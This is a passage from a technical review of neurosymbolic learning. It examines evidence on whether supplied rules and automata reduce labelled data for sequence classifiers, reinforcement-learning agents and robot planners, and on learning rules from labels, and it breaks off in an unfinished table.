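Gabriel and Wang's data also shows why running a program is not enough to check a translation. Their converter turns "if A, then B or C" into the two rules "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", which together imply more than the original. In the workshop example, "sparks mean cutting or welding" would become "sparks mean cutting" and "sparks mean welding". They kept only problems whose programs returned the right label, but a distorted rule passes that test whenever the answer doesn't depend on it.

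### Data efficiency or interpretability

Prompted systems need very few task labels, at most 17 examples per task in the study by Stein and colleagues. This supports the claim of data efficiency only in a limited sense, because the saving comes from pretraining, and the same model needs no more labels to answer without a program. Adding the program did improve accuracy, by 12 points for a small model on syllogisms. For GPT-5, the gain was almost zero on short problems and grew as problems got longer.

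Stein and colleagues accept that training can still help in specialised domains where pretraining data is scarce, and they recommend fine-tuning a pretrained model there instead of starting from scratch. They regard choosing the symbols and program as the main remaining problem. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) approaches this problem by deriving programs from labelled images.

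The evidence for interpretability is stronger. As with NS-DR's program, a solver's answer depends only on symbols that the reader can see. Anyone who knows the notation can find "noncomputer(x)" in a failed syllogism, correct it and run the prover again. But the translation from sentence to formula is as opaque as any other output of a neural network, so the reader has to check each formula against the original text.

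## Do given rules reduce the labelled data a sequence classifier needs?

Towell and Shavlik could estimate how many labels rules save on DNA sequences. The main recent tests on images and video don't allow this estimate, because the researchers trained every model on one fixed dataset and compared the scores. A neurosymbolic model that scores higher would presumably need fewer labels to match its rival, but the scores don't show how many fewer. Models given a rule beat end-to-end networks on two of the three main tests. On the third, supplying all the rules lowered accuracy on four of six tasks.

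### Digits that follow business rules

Umili and colleagues built the first test from Declare, a collection of business-process patterns that includes the workshop's precedence rule. They translated each pattern into an automaton over two symbols and represented the symbols with handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST. The training set covered every trace of one to five symbols, with one label per trace. The test traces had 10 or 15 symbols and used handwritten digits that were not in the training set.

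DeepDFA, NeSyA and the fuzzy automaton received the rule, but the three end-to-end networks (a transformer and two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM) did not. All six models used the same convolutional network to read the images. Averaged over 20 rules, DeepDFA had higher test accuracy than all three end-to-end networks. It was also slightly ahead of NeSyA and further ahead of the fuzzy automaton. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the exact gaps are hard to state.

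Two symbols allow 62 traces of up to five steps (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), and the training set covered them all. More labelled traces of this length would have added new handwriting but no new orderings. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model can apply what it learned from traces of up to five steps to traces of 15 steps, and it is a poor guide to how many labels the model needs.

In principle, the short traces contain enough information to recover a simple rule. If two automata with at most three states each classify any trace differently, they also differ on a trace of five steps or fewer. A learner given the symbols and restricted to such automata could therefore identify the workshop's rule from the 62 traces. A recurrent network is not restricted in this way, so it can fit every training trace and still make errors at the tenth step.

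Umili and colleagues trained each model ten times per rule and kept the seven runs with the highest training accuracy. A developer could do the same, since this takes no extra labels, but the averages then don't show how often training fails. If three runs in ten ended at 50% and the rest at 100%, the average would be 85% over all ten runs but 100% over the best seven. Neurosymbolic training can fail in this way, as it often did in DeepProbLog's coin experiment. The selection may therefore raise the averages of the models with rules more than those of the others.

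The end-to-end networks were also small, with two layers of 24 or 64 units. The smaller version did better, which suggests that the larger one was overfitting.

Manginas and colleagues ran a related test on the driving rule and two harder rules, the hardest with six states and five symbols. They trained NeSyA on only 200 labelled sequences for each rule. With ten pictures per sequence, its accuracy on new sequences was between 98% and 100%. But the pictures were emojis with some added noise, and the test included no end-to-end network for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from the rule.

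### Two people in a surveillance video

CAVIAR is a collection of staged surveillance videos in which actors walk around, sit down, meet and leave objects behind. Manginas and colleagues selected videos with two people and had a model classify each frame by whether the two were meeting, moving together or doing neither. The model received a cropped image of each person and an indicator of whether they were close to each other.

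In NeSyA, the perception module classifies each person as inactive, active, walking or running. An automaton with three states, one for each possible event, then identifies the event. Umili and colleagues later gave DeepDFA the same automaton. Four activities for each of two people, plus whether the two are close together, make nine symbols, which would allow 512 combinations. Since each person can do only one activity at a time, DeepDFA needed only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.

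The two end-to-end networks used the same convolutional network, followed by an LSTM or a transformer. All the models were trained on eight videos, tested on three others and scored by macro F1. For each type of event, F1 combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of the event's frames that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the three types, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows test scores over ten runs, with standard deviations, at three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights.

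| Model | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyA | 0.60 ± 0.18 | 0.85 ± 0.20 | 0.81 ± 0.18 |
| DeepDFA | 0.53 ± 0.16 | 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.18 |
| Transformer | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.16 | 0.78 ± 0.14 |
| LSTM | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.35 ± 0.19 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |

At their best learning rates, the neurosymbolic models each scored 0.85, the transformer 0.78 and the LSTM 0.56. (The text of the DeepDFA paper gives 0.75 as the limit for the end-to-end networks, but its table has 0.78.) The two papers report identical figures for NeSyA, the transformer and the LSTM, so the DeepDFA paper adds a result for DeepDFA but doesn't independently confirm the others.

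The dataset was too small to set videos aside for choosing the learning rate, so each model's best score is its highest score on the test videos. This favours all four models, especially the end-to-end networks. At a learning rate of 0.0001, where every model had its highest training score, the transformer scored 0.68 on the test videos and the LSTM scored 0.35. Choosing the rate by training score would have widened the neurosymbolic models' lead over the transformer from 0.07 to 0.17.

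Chance is a more serious problem, because the lead of 0.07 is about the size of its standard error (0.08 for NeSyA and 0.06 for DeepDFA), the amount by which luck alone would typically shift it. The lead over the LSTM is more than three times its standard error, but the LSTM was a weak baseline. Labelling every frame "meeting" would score 0.22, while the LSTM scored only 0.15 at the lowest learning rate.

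Repeating the training also doesn't measure how much the results depend on the choice of test videos. All ten runs were tested on the same three videos, in which people were meeting in 49% of frames, compared with 24% in the training videos. Three other videos might have produced a different ranking. Manginas and colleagues themselves advise taking the results "with a grain of salt".

The rule may have helped by reducing overfitting. At the middle learning rate, the transformer fitted the training videos perfectly but scored only 0.68 on new ones, while NeSyA scored 0.87 on the training videos and 0.85 on new ones. NeSyA can reach its answer only through four activities and a three-state automaton, so it is much less able to memorise particular videos.

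The rule was also guaranteed to be correct for every frame, as addition is for digits. CAVIAR includes events that people marked by hand, but people and the automaton sometimes disagree about when an event starts or ends. Manginas and colleagues therefore ran the automaton on the human labels for walking, running and so on, and used its output as the correct answers. The score would probably be lower against the human judgments of the events. Labels were also less scarce than "eight videos" suggests, because every frame had one, giving 2,675 labels for training.

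### Rules about order combined with arithmetic

Lorello, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *LTLZinc*, introduced a generator of harder tasks. Each step of a sequence shows three to five images of digits or clothes. Some rules, which they call constraints, concern the images within one step, such as "the first digit is less than the sum of the other two". A temporal formula then states when the constraints must hold. The six tasks are, in simplified form:

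1. Two garments are in alphabetical order exactly when three others match two steps later.
2. After three steps in a row with two garments in alphabetical order, three others match.
3. One digit is less than the sum of two others until the next step shows three different digits.
4. The same rule applies, but images of clothes stand for two of the three digits.
5. Two pairs of digits have equal sums at every other step.
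6. Two different equations between three digits alternate.

Each task had 320 generated sequences for training, 40 for choosing between models and 40 for testing. The pipeline had separate parts for recognising images, checking constraints and tracking the state of the automaton. Each of the last two parts could be either a program with the given rules or a small neural network that had to learn them, so one kind of rule could be supplied without the other.

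The table shows the accuracy of the final verdicts on sequences of 10 to 20 steps, where guessing would give 50%. Scallop applied the constraints wherever the pipeline had them.

| Task | Constraints and automaton given | Only constraints given | Only automaton given | Neither given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 92% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 71% | 88% | 74% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 45% | 69% | 45% |
| 4 | 90% | 52% | 62% | 47% |
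| 5 | 60% | 98% | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 52% | 83% | 50% | 73% |
| Average | 70% | 76% | 59% | 71% |

Lorello and colleagues conclude that purely neural pipelines can't adequately capture these tasks. The final verdicts support this only on tasks 3 and 4. On average, the pipeline with no rules did as well as the one with all of them. Supplying only the constraints, which are the rules about single steps, gave the best average, so they were more useful here than the rule about time. With only 40 test sequences, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 6 points, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The differences on tasks 1, 3 and 4 are far too large to be sampling error.

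The correct automaton most likely reduced accuracy to chance because one wrongly evaluated constraint can make it reject a whole sequence. In task 1, the formula must hold at every step, and the pipeline evaluated each constraint correctly about 92% of the time. A sequence of 15 steps requires about 30 such evaluations, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.92³⁰, or 8%. The automaton would therefore reject nearly every sequence, including those that follow the rule. Since half the test sequences break the rule, the accuracy is 50%.

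Tasks 5 and 6 also have conditions that apply at every step. The given automaton did best on tasks 3 and 4, where the formula is an "until", which can be settled early, and mistakes after that point don't matter.

A network that learns to track the state can adjust to the kinds of mistakes the earlier parts make. It may also learn a shortcut instead of the rule. Once a sequence has broken the rule in task 1, the generator fills the remaining steps arbitrarily, and three random garments of five possible kinds all match only one time in 25. The network could therefore learn just that sequences with few matching garments have usually broken the rule.

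Another possible cause is that the pipeline calculates probabilities inexactly. Lorello and colleagues give an example with three images, A, B and C, and two constraints. The first is that A and B differ, and the second is that A is twice B or B is twice C. Given the image classifier's output, the probability that both constraints fail is 3%. If ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, calculates each constraint's probability exactly and the automaton multiplies the results, the answer is 1.8%, because multiplying ignores that both constraints depend on the same images. The version of Scallop in the experiment gives 41%, because it counts only the most likely combination of symbols for each constraint. This approximation is unlikely to be the main cause, because the pipelines with a given automaton had almost the same accuracy with ProbLog as with Scallop.

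Training also failed more often with given rules. Lorello and colleagues used three random seeds and discarded every run in which the gradients became infinite or undefined. They report that this left fewer runs for the pipelines with rules, so the averages leave out some of those pipelines' failures. On task 5, the image classifier in the pipeline with all the rules had an average accuracy of 40%, with a standard deviation of 51 points. Three runs would produce these figures if the classifier read nearly every digit correctly in one run and guessed in the other two. The 60% in the table is therefore probably the average of one good run and two failed ones.

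### How many labels LTLZinc supplies

LTLZinc does not test learning from few labels. All the pipelines received the correct class of every image, the truth of every constraint and the state of the automaton at every step, as well as the verdict on each sequence. For task 3, that is about 90 labels per sequence, or 29,000 in the whole training set. The image classifier was also trained on labelled images before the rest of the pipeline, because training otherwise diverged on all but very simple tasks.

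Andreoni and colleagues argue that the benchmark's additional labels and pretrained image classifier make it less suitable for judging how well methods work when only the final answer is labelled. They also object that it mixes constraints with temporal rules, which makes the contribution of the temporal part hard to isolate, and that it requires labels for the automaton's states, which excludes methods without an automaton. These objections hold even though their own system, ∂LTLf, is one of the excluded methods.

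The extra labels, which give the automaton's state at every step, provide a network with a good deal of information about the rule, although as examples and not as a formula. This was enough for the learned networks to beat the given automaton on tasks 1, 2, 5 and 6, but not on tasks 3 and 4. On those two tasks, the pipelines that had to learn the automaton still scored close to 50% even when sequences of 50 to 100 steps supplied about five times as many labels.

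### Who received the rule

In the Declare and CAVIAR tests, the neurosymbolic models received the rule and the end-to-end networks did not. This is a reasonable comparison for a workshop owner who already has the rule and only wants to know which system gives better verdicts. But it doesn't show how much of any gain comes from the rule itself and how much from the neurosymbolic design, since almost any model might improve if it learned the rule in some other way.

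One way to give a GRU the rule is to train it on generated data. The workshop's automaton can label any number of symbol sequences automatically, so a developer could train the GRU on a million of them before using any video. The developer would then connect the GRU to a perception module and continue training on the supervisor's verdicts. The GRU would contain the same rule as the automaton, but in its weights. The calculation for small automata suggests that learning the rule from generated sequences would be easy, at least for a learner that could search through all the automata.

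Another way to use the rule is to add an auxiliary loss, a training term that penalises the network for contradicting it. On CAVIAR, the network could predict each person's activity as well as the event, and be penalised whenever the automaton would derive a different event from those activities. The rule would then guide training, but the network's answers could still contradict it. Neither the Declare test nor the CAVIAR test included a network of either kind.

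The results also depend on the design of the baseline, as they did when DeepProbLog learned to add digits. On CAVIAR, the transformer had 2.66 million trainable weights, or about 1,000 per labelled frame, while NeSyA and DeepDFA had about 97. This difference may explain some of the transformer's overfitting, but it can't explain all the results, because the LSTM had only about 149 weights per frame and did worse than the transformer.

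No model in the Declare or CAVIAR tests started from a pretrained network, so every perception module had to learn what a zero or a walking person looks like from the task's own data. A modern vision-language model already recognises such things, so these scores are a poor guide to the gap a developer would see in 2026. Pretraining would help both designs, since NeSyA's perception module could also start from a pretrained model. It would reduce the part of the gap due to learning to recognise images, but not necessarily the part due to learning the rule. For example, Chen, Vergari and Zhao fine-tuned a vision-language model on short rows of binary digits, and it did no better than chance on longer ones.

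### What happens with more or fewer labels

Some recent experiments vary the number of labels, but only for neurosymbolic models. Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space*, trained Scallop on images of three digits labelled with their sum. It recognised 99% of single digits when trained on all the data, 43% when trained on 100 labelled sums, and 24% when trained on 100 sums of four digits. Giving Scallop the rules of addition was therefore far from enough for accurate recognition with so few labels.

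When two images of digits are labelled only with their sum, many pairs of digits could be correct. Nine pairs add up to 8, for example, and a system trained on few examples has little basis for choosing among them. CLIPPER, a method from Naik and colleagues, narrows the choice by assuming that images that look alike show the same symbol. Suppose the first image in a pair with the sum 8 closely resembles the first image in a pair with the sum 2. That image must then be a 0, 1 or 2, so only three of the nine pairs remain.

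Sometimes these comparisons conflict. If the same image also resembles one from a pair with the sum 16, it would have to be a 7, 8 or 9 as well, and no possibility would be left. CLIPPER therefore solves an optimisation problem, removing as many combinations as it can while leaving at least one for every example. In tests with 100 sums of three digits, it removed about a fifth of the combinations and kept the correct one in 89% to 96% of cases.

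With CLIPPER, Scallop's accuracy on those 100 sums rose from 43% to 60%. The standard deviations over three runs were 14 and 18 points, so the size of this gain is uncertain. The benefit disappeared with plentiful data. On sums of three harder images (photographs of animals and vehicles that stood for digits), accuracy with 10,000 examples fell slightly, from 88.7% to 87.4%.

Naik and colleagues also tested a task about order, using videos of a game character from MUGEN. Each video comes with a list of the character's actions in the right order but without their timing. The system has to learn which action each frame shows, and is tested on picking the list that matches a new video. The table shows accuracy for Scallop and for Dolphin, which uses fuzzy logic in this experiment.

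| System | 250 training videos | 500 training videos |
|---|---|---|
| Scallop | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| Scallop with CLIPPER | 27.1% | 74.9% |
| Dolphin | 33.8% | 33.9% |
| Dolphin with CLIPPER | 83.7% | 86.6% |

Doubling the number of labelled videos hardly helped either system when it had only the rule. Dolphin with CLIPPER did far better on 250 videos than Dolphin alone did on 500, so on this task making better use of the unlabelled frames helped more than doubling the number of labels. However, each figure comes from a single run, and Scallop's jump from 27.1% to 74.9% may be partly due to chance. Naik and colleagues did not train an end-to-end network on these tasks, so we can't tell from these figures whether the rule itself reduced the number of labels needed.

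## Do given rules help agents that learn by acting?

In the tests on digits and surveillance video, researchers supplied the training sequences, but an agent that learns by reinforcement has to produce its own. It tries actions, receives a reward (a number) after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy, the network that chooses its actions, to collect more reward. A known rule could be used to track how far the agent has got with a task and to help it learn to recognise the things the task mentions.

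### Rewards that depend on history

In one example from Umili and colleagues, a robot moves around a small grid modelled on the video game Minecraft. It has to visit a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, and then a door, without stepping on lava. At each step it sees a picture of the grid showing its own position. When it reaches the door, the picture looks the same whether or not it has visited the gem, but the task is finished only if it has. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so it cannot handle such a task without memory.

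A reward machine provides that memory. It is an automaton that reads a symbol for each cell the robot enters and attaches a reward to each state. Six states are enough for this task. The table lists two rewards for each state: a sparse one, which marks only success and failure, and a dense one, which rises as the robot gets closer to finishing.

| State | Symbols that change it | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
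|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visited | Pickaxe, gem, lava | 0 | Low |
| Only pickaxe visited | Gem, lava | 0 | Medium |
| Only gem visited | Pickaxe, lava | 0 | Medium |
| Both visited | Door, lava | 0 | High |
| Finished | – | Positive | Highest |
| Failed | – | Negative | Lowest |

The picture and the automaton's state together give the policy all the information it needs. But an ordinary reward machine works only if someone has supplied a way to read the symbols from the picture.

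Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) removed this requirement in *Neural Reward Machines*. Their agent is given the automaton but isn't told what a pickaxe looks like. A perception module predicts the symbol for each observation, and a DeepDFA layer with frozen weights turns these predictions into probabilities for the automaton's states. The policy receives these probabilities along with the observation. The rewards train the perception module as well as the policy. Every 120 episodes, the system retrains the module on the recorded episodes so that the rewards the automaton predicts match those the agent received.

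This makes the two parts depend on each other. A policy that acts at random produces few episodes that the perception module can learn from, and a poor perception module gives the policy misleading information about its progress.

### Results with dense and sparse rewards

The February 2026 DeepDFA paper compares this agent with two others that use the same learning algorithm. One has a reward machine with perfect symbols and serves as an upper limit on performance. The other has a recurrent network and learns from rewards alone. The agent observes its two coordinates in the "map" environment and a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in the "image" environment. The first class of tasks requires the agent to visit items, some in a fixed order, and the second class adds items to avoid. The highest possible total reward is 100 in both classes, and the lowest is 0 in the first and −100 in the second.

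| Reward | Tasks | Perfect symbols | Neural reward machine | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Visits | 100 | Close to 100 | Lower |
| Dense | Visits and avoidance | 100 | Close to 100 | Much lower |
| Sparse | Visits | 70–80, then falling | Lower | Slightly lower still |
| Sparse | Visits and avoidance | About 0 | About 0 | Lower |

With dense rewards, the agent that had to learn its symbols did nearly as well as the one that had them from the start, especially in the map environment. With sparse rewards on visiting tasks, it did only slightly better than the recurrent network.

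A total score of 0 on the sparse avoidance tasks means that the agents avoided the forbidden items without completing the task, and an agent that never moved would also score 0. Umili and colleagues still count these tasks as a success because the neural reward machine matched agents given perfect symbols, and beat them on images.

The dense-reward result is also limited because calculating the reward requires an environment that can detect the pickaxe and has access to the automaton, so the environment effectively labels the robot's progress at every step. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody would first have to build a detector for each item, which learning the symbols was supposed to make unnecessary.

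It is also unclear how much of the lead over the recurrent network comes from the rule. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) repeated the 2024 experiments with an agent that also had to learn the automaton. This agent still generally earned more reward than a recurrent network, most clearly on avoidance tasks. Some of the advantage may therefore come from structuring memory as an automaton, even when the rule is not given.

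### Why sparse rewards teach so little

In the pickaxe task, the sparse reward is 0 in the first four of the six states. If an episode ends with the robot still in one of those four, a perception module that labels every cell "empty" predicts every reward correctly. The episode then produces no error that training could use to correct the module, even if the robot walked over the pickaxe and the gem.

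An episode that reaches "finished" is more informative. Only the door leads there, so the last observation must show the door, and the robot must have visited the pickaxe and the gem earlier. The reward does not indicate which cells held them. If the robot crossed 20 cells on the way, the module has to compare many successful episodes to identify the right ones, but an untrained robot rarely succeeds.

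The "failed" state is much easier to learn from. Lava sends the agent there from any of the first four states, and the negative reward is immediate, so the agent can identify the cell from a single mistake. This explains why the agents in the sparse avoidance tasks learned what to avoid but not what to collect.

With the dense reward, the first visit to the gem raises the reward immediately, which shows that the cell contains either the gem or the pickaxe. The reward never distinguishes the two items, because the states that follow have the same value. This ambiguity is harmless in this task because the order does not matter.

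*Neural Reward Machines* counts such confusions. In a task with five symbols where the agent must visit three items in any order, 24 of the 3,125 ways to rename the symbols, including the correct one, fit every possible sequence of dense rewards. The three items can trade names in six ways, and each of the two irrelevant symbols can take either irrelevant name, which gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24.

If the agent could try every sequence of visits, the sparse reward would rule out all but the same 24 renamings. Any other renaming would eventually predict a success that did not occur or miss one that did. In this task, sparse rewards therefore make the episodes that would identify the symbols rare, but do not make the symbols harder to identify in principle.

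Sparse rewards also hurt the policy directly. Even with perfect symbols, the agent reached only 70–80 on visiting tasks before its performance declined, so better grounding alone would not have solved the problem.

### Many tasks instead of dense rewards

Training on many tasks can make up for sparse rewards. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on 10,000 different formulas. Each formula had its own automaton, but all shared one perception module. The reward was 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, and they also discarded most episodes in which every reward was 0. A wrong name that fits the rewards of one task is likely to fail on another, just as He and Li's network could identify digits from two kinds of sums when neither kind was enough alone.

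They used a grid with a new layout in every episode and a continuous plane with coloured zones. The table compares their agent with one that had perfect symbols and with a 2020 method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu that also lacks them. The figures are average total rewards. The "longer" tasks did not occur in training.

| Environment | Tasks | Symbols learned | Perfect symbols | 2020 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
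| Grid | Sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid | Longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid | Sequences with avoidance | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid | Longer, with avoidance | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Plane | Sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Plane | Sequences with avoidance | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

On the grid, the perception module had learned the symbols after about 1 million frames, 5% of the training run. On the plane, it labelled more than 95% of observations correctly even in the avoidance tasks, but the agent failed at those tasks, and so did the agent with perfect symbols. The hard part there was learning to move, which the rule does not help with.

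This experiment shows that an agent can learn the symbols from sparse rewards, but not how much it gains from being given the formulas, because all three agents received them. It also requires thousands of tasks that share the same few symbols, which a workshop with one rule could not supply.

### A planner against a robot model

The block-puzzle results that Marcus cites come from *The Price Is Not Right*, by Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University. The paper compares a neurosymbolic system with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

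The task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack from one place to another, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. A simulated robot arm did this with blocks. The neurosymbolic system first uses a classical planner to find a sequence of moves. It then detects the blocks and estimates their positions, and small networks trained on demonstrations use these estimates to carry out each move.

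Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of π0. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received a correct plan, one step at a time.

| Measure | Neurosymbolic | π0 alone | π0 with correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 300 | 300 |
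| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

The gap in demonstrations is larger than 50 versus 300 suggests, because each of the system's 50 demonstrations showed a single move, whereas 150 of π0's 300 showed a complete game, which takes at least seven moves. But the 50 came with extra information: a person had labelled the steps, and the data specified which moves could follow one another. The system inferred its planning rules from this information, which partly answers the objection that somebody has to write the rules, although it still relied on human labels.

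Planning explains less of the three-block result than one might infer from the overall success rates. If errors are independent, a robot that succeeds at each move 87% of the time would complete seven moves in a row in 38% of attempts (0.87⁷), close to π0's 34%. At 99% per move, it would do so in 93% of attempts, close to the neurosymbolic system's 95%. Duggan and colleagues likewise found that π0 failed mainly because it missed its target positions, not because it chose the wrong order.

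The version with a correct plan supports this reading. It did not follow the plan reliably and did not complete a single game. With four blocks, it tended to carry the first block to the right, as in the three-block game, although its instruction was to put the block in the middle.

The four-block game is a better test of the rules than the three-block game. With an 87% success rate per move, the chance of completing all fifteen moves would still be about 12%, but π0 alone scored zero because it repeated the movements of the three-block game. The planner computed a longer plan instead.

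### How far the result carries over

The Tower of Hanoi suits a planner almost perfectly because a short list of which block rests on what describes the whole situation, every move has a predictable result, and the rule for legal moves fits in one sentence. Folding a towel has no comparable list of states and moves. Duggan and colleagues limit their recommendation to tasks with explicit procedural constraints, such as industrial assembly.

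The comparison also covers only one VLA, and only in simulation. The standard training script for π0 included a conversion meant for a different kind of movement data, and Duggan and colleagues left it on. They report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern, but they give no figures.

Tufts University announced the work under the title *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* and said the approach could use 100 times less energy. The measured savings were about 80-fold in training, about tenfold per three-block attempt, and about 27-fold per completed game when the energy spent on failures is counted. None of these figures includes the energy used to pretrain π0.

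Savings were smaller when researchers kept the VLA and added a planner. In *SkipVLA* (2026), a classical planner took over some steps in three pick-and-place tasks on a real robot. Energy per successful trial fell by 29.1% with π0.5, a successor to π0, and by 52.4% with another model, MolmoAct2.

Gains in accuracy also shrink on more varied tasks. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *NS-VLA*, which splits an instruction into a symbolic plan and tracks which step the robot has reached. It succeeded in 76.5% of tasks on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 71.2% for the same VLA without these additions. On a real robot, success rose from 40% to 60%. Some of the improvement may come from the method's further round of learning by trial and error.

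Rules written in advance seem to help more when the hard part is choosing actions than when it is moving an arm. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model explores its surroundings and describes them in symbols, and a search program then plans using explicit rules about when each action is possible. In this setup, models with 4 to 27 billion weights substantially outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from images.

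A robot can also solve the Tower of Hanoi without given rules or named symbols. In *Vector-Quantized World Model*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on short recordings of a real robot at play, none of which showed a full solution. The system picks out a limited set of states that its controller can reliably reach, learns which states lead to which, and searches for the shortest path to the goal. It solved the puzzle in every trial, while the VLAs they tested succeeded only if the solution was in their training data. On this puzzle, explicit search seems to matter more than whether the rules are given or learned. The system's states have no names, but each corresponds to a recorded camera frame, so a person could at least look at the planned sequence.

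## What happens when the rules must be learned as well?

Most of the savings reported so far depend on a rule that a person wrote, and Andreoni and colleagues treat a supplied rule as part of the field's standard task. If nobody knows the rule, the system has to learn it from the same yes-or-no labels it uses to learn the symbols. Every error is then harder to interpret, because a wrong verdict on a workshop recording could come from a misread clip or a wrong rule.

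### Learning an automaton by gradient descent

DeepDFA began as a method for learning rules. In the 2024 paper that introduced it, Umili and colleagues trained it to learn the whole transition table from symbol traces labelled "accept" or "reject". Its softmax turns each row of weights into probabilities, so training can gradually shift probability from one next state to another.

For example, the system might be learning what "inspecting" does in the workshop's "waiting" state. Its weights are 1 for staying in "waiting", 2 for moving to "cleared" and 0 for moving to "broken". At a temperature of 1, the softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.2, the same weights give 0.007, 0.993 and almost 0, which is close to a definite rule. Training starts at a temperature of 1, when the table is easy to change, and lowers it by 0.1% after each pass through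 the data. After training, the developer reads off the table at a temperature near zero, and a standard algorithm merges any states that behave identically.

Umili and colleagues first tested DeepDFA on the Tomita languages, seven small rules over two symbols, and it recovered all seven exactly. They then generated random automata with 10 to 30 states and tested on traces up to three times as long as the longest in training. The table shows test accuracy for automata with three symbols. One comparison method is an exact solver that looks for the smallest automaton consistent with every label. The other trains a recurrent network and then extracts an automaton from it.

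| True number of states | DeepDFA | Exact solver | Extracted from a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.4% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 100% | 69.5% |
| 30 | 100% | Out of memory | 61.7% |

The results for DeepDFA and the extraction method are averages over the best five of ten runs, so they leave out the failures. With 20 states, DeepDFA took about a minute and the exact solver about 14 minutes.

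The difference was larger when 1% of the training labels were wrong. The exact solver ran out of memory on every random automaton, probably because it needs many extra states to agree with the wrong labels. DeepDFA can ignore a few labels that don't fit, and its average accuracy over all ten runs stayed between 93.6% and 99.6%.

DeepDFA needs to be much larger than the automaton it is learning. In one test with a 20-state automaton, it worked best when it had at least 70 states. To learn the 90 transitions of a 30-state automaton with three symbols, it trained about 120,000 weights. These experiments don't measure data efficiency, because Umili and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels or report how well an ordinary recurrent network classified the same traces.

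In *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, Dhayalkar (2025) applied gradient descent to automata that choose their next state at random, and reported exact recovery. But the method learns from the exact probability that the true automaton accepts each sequence, which a supervisor who marks recordings "yes" or "no" could not supply. Dhayalkar's proof also covers only how closely a network can fit its training sequences, so it doesn't show how many examples would be enough.

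### Learning the symbols at the same time

All these methods received the symbols directly. With images, the system must also learn which symbols the images represent. Dewidar and Umili built an agent that learned this from rewards alone. They told the agent that there were five symbols, an assumption they call unrealistic for many real tasks. The number of automaton states mattered much less, since agents with 5 and 30 states earned almost the same rewards. They measured only rewards, so it is unclear whether the learned automata matched the true ones.

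Even a perfect learner could not work out which name belongs to which symbol, because swapping two symbols in both the perception module and the transition table would leave every prediction the same. With five symbols, 120 versions of the system are equally good. A person would have to name each symbol afterwards by looking at what it responds to.

*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) describes several systems that search for rules written as logic programs. One of them, MetaAbd, alternates between guessing the rule and training the network. Suppose each pair of digit images is labelled with a number, and the rule could be "add" or "multiply". If a pair is labelled 81, the rule must be "multiply", because two digits add up to 18 at most, and both images must show a 9. If a pair is labelled 5, the digits could be 1 and 5 in either order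 under "multiply", or any of six ordered pairs under "add". The system looks for the program and digits that together best explain the labels, given the network's current predictions for the images. It then trains the network on those digits and repeats the search.

Thoma and colleagues report that MetaAbd was more accurate and more data-efficient than end-to-end networks. This is the best sign so far that a system can still save some data when it has to find the rule. But they also note that most such systems start from background knowledge or rule templates. In the example, somebody had to supply addition and multiplication, and the search is much easier when it is limited to a few operations that include the right one.

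### Evolving rules together with the network

Thoma and colleagues built a system that starts with an empty list of rules. Each example is a row of eight handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, with a yes-or-no label. A hidden list of rules determines the label, and later rules override earlier ones. One list starts with "if the first three images are 2s, answer yes", followed by "if the first three are 2s and the fourth is a 1, answer no". These are not rules about time, because they use position only to identify each image.

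The system improves its rules by trial and selection. In each generation, it copies the current best model, giving some copies a new random rule and others a simpler version of the latest rule, with one condition removed. A few copies keep the old rules. The system briefly trains two versions of each variant, one that inherits the trained network and one that starts with a fresh network. It then selects a new parent to copy, usually from those that improved on the old one. It stops when a model is right on 99% of validation examples, or after 500 generations.

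To train a network, the system lists every combination of symbols that would produce the label under the current rules, and uses weighted model counting to raise their total probability. The rules don't need gradients, so they can be ordinary "if" statements with exceptions.

Thoma and colleagues generated 30 hidden lists of rules and five datasets for each, which gave 150 runs. They trained an end-to-end network with the same image-reading layers on the same data.

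| Measure | Evolved rules and network | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
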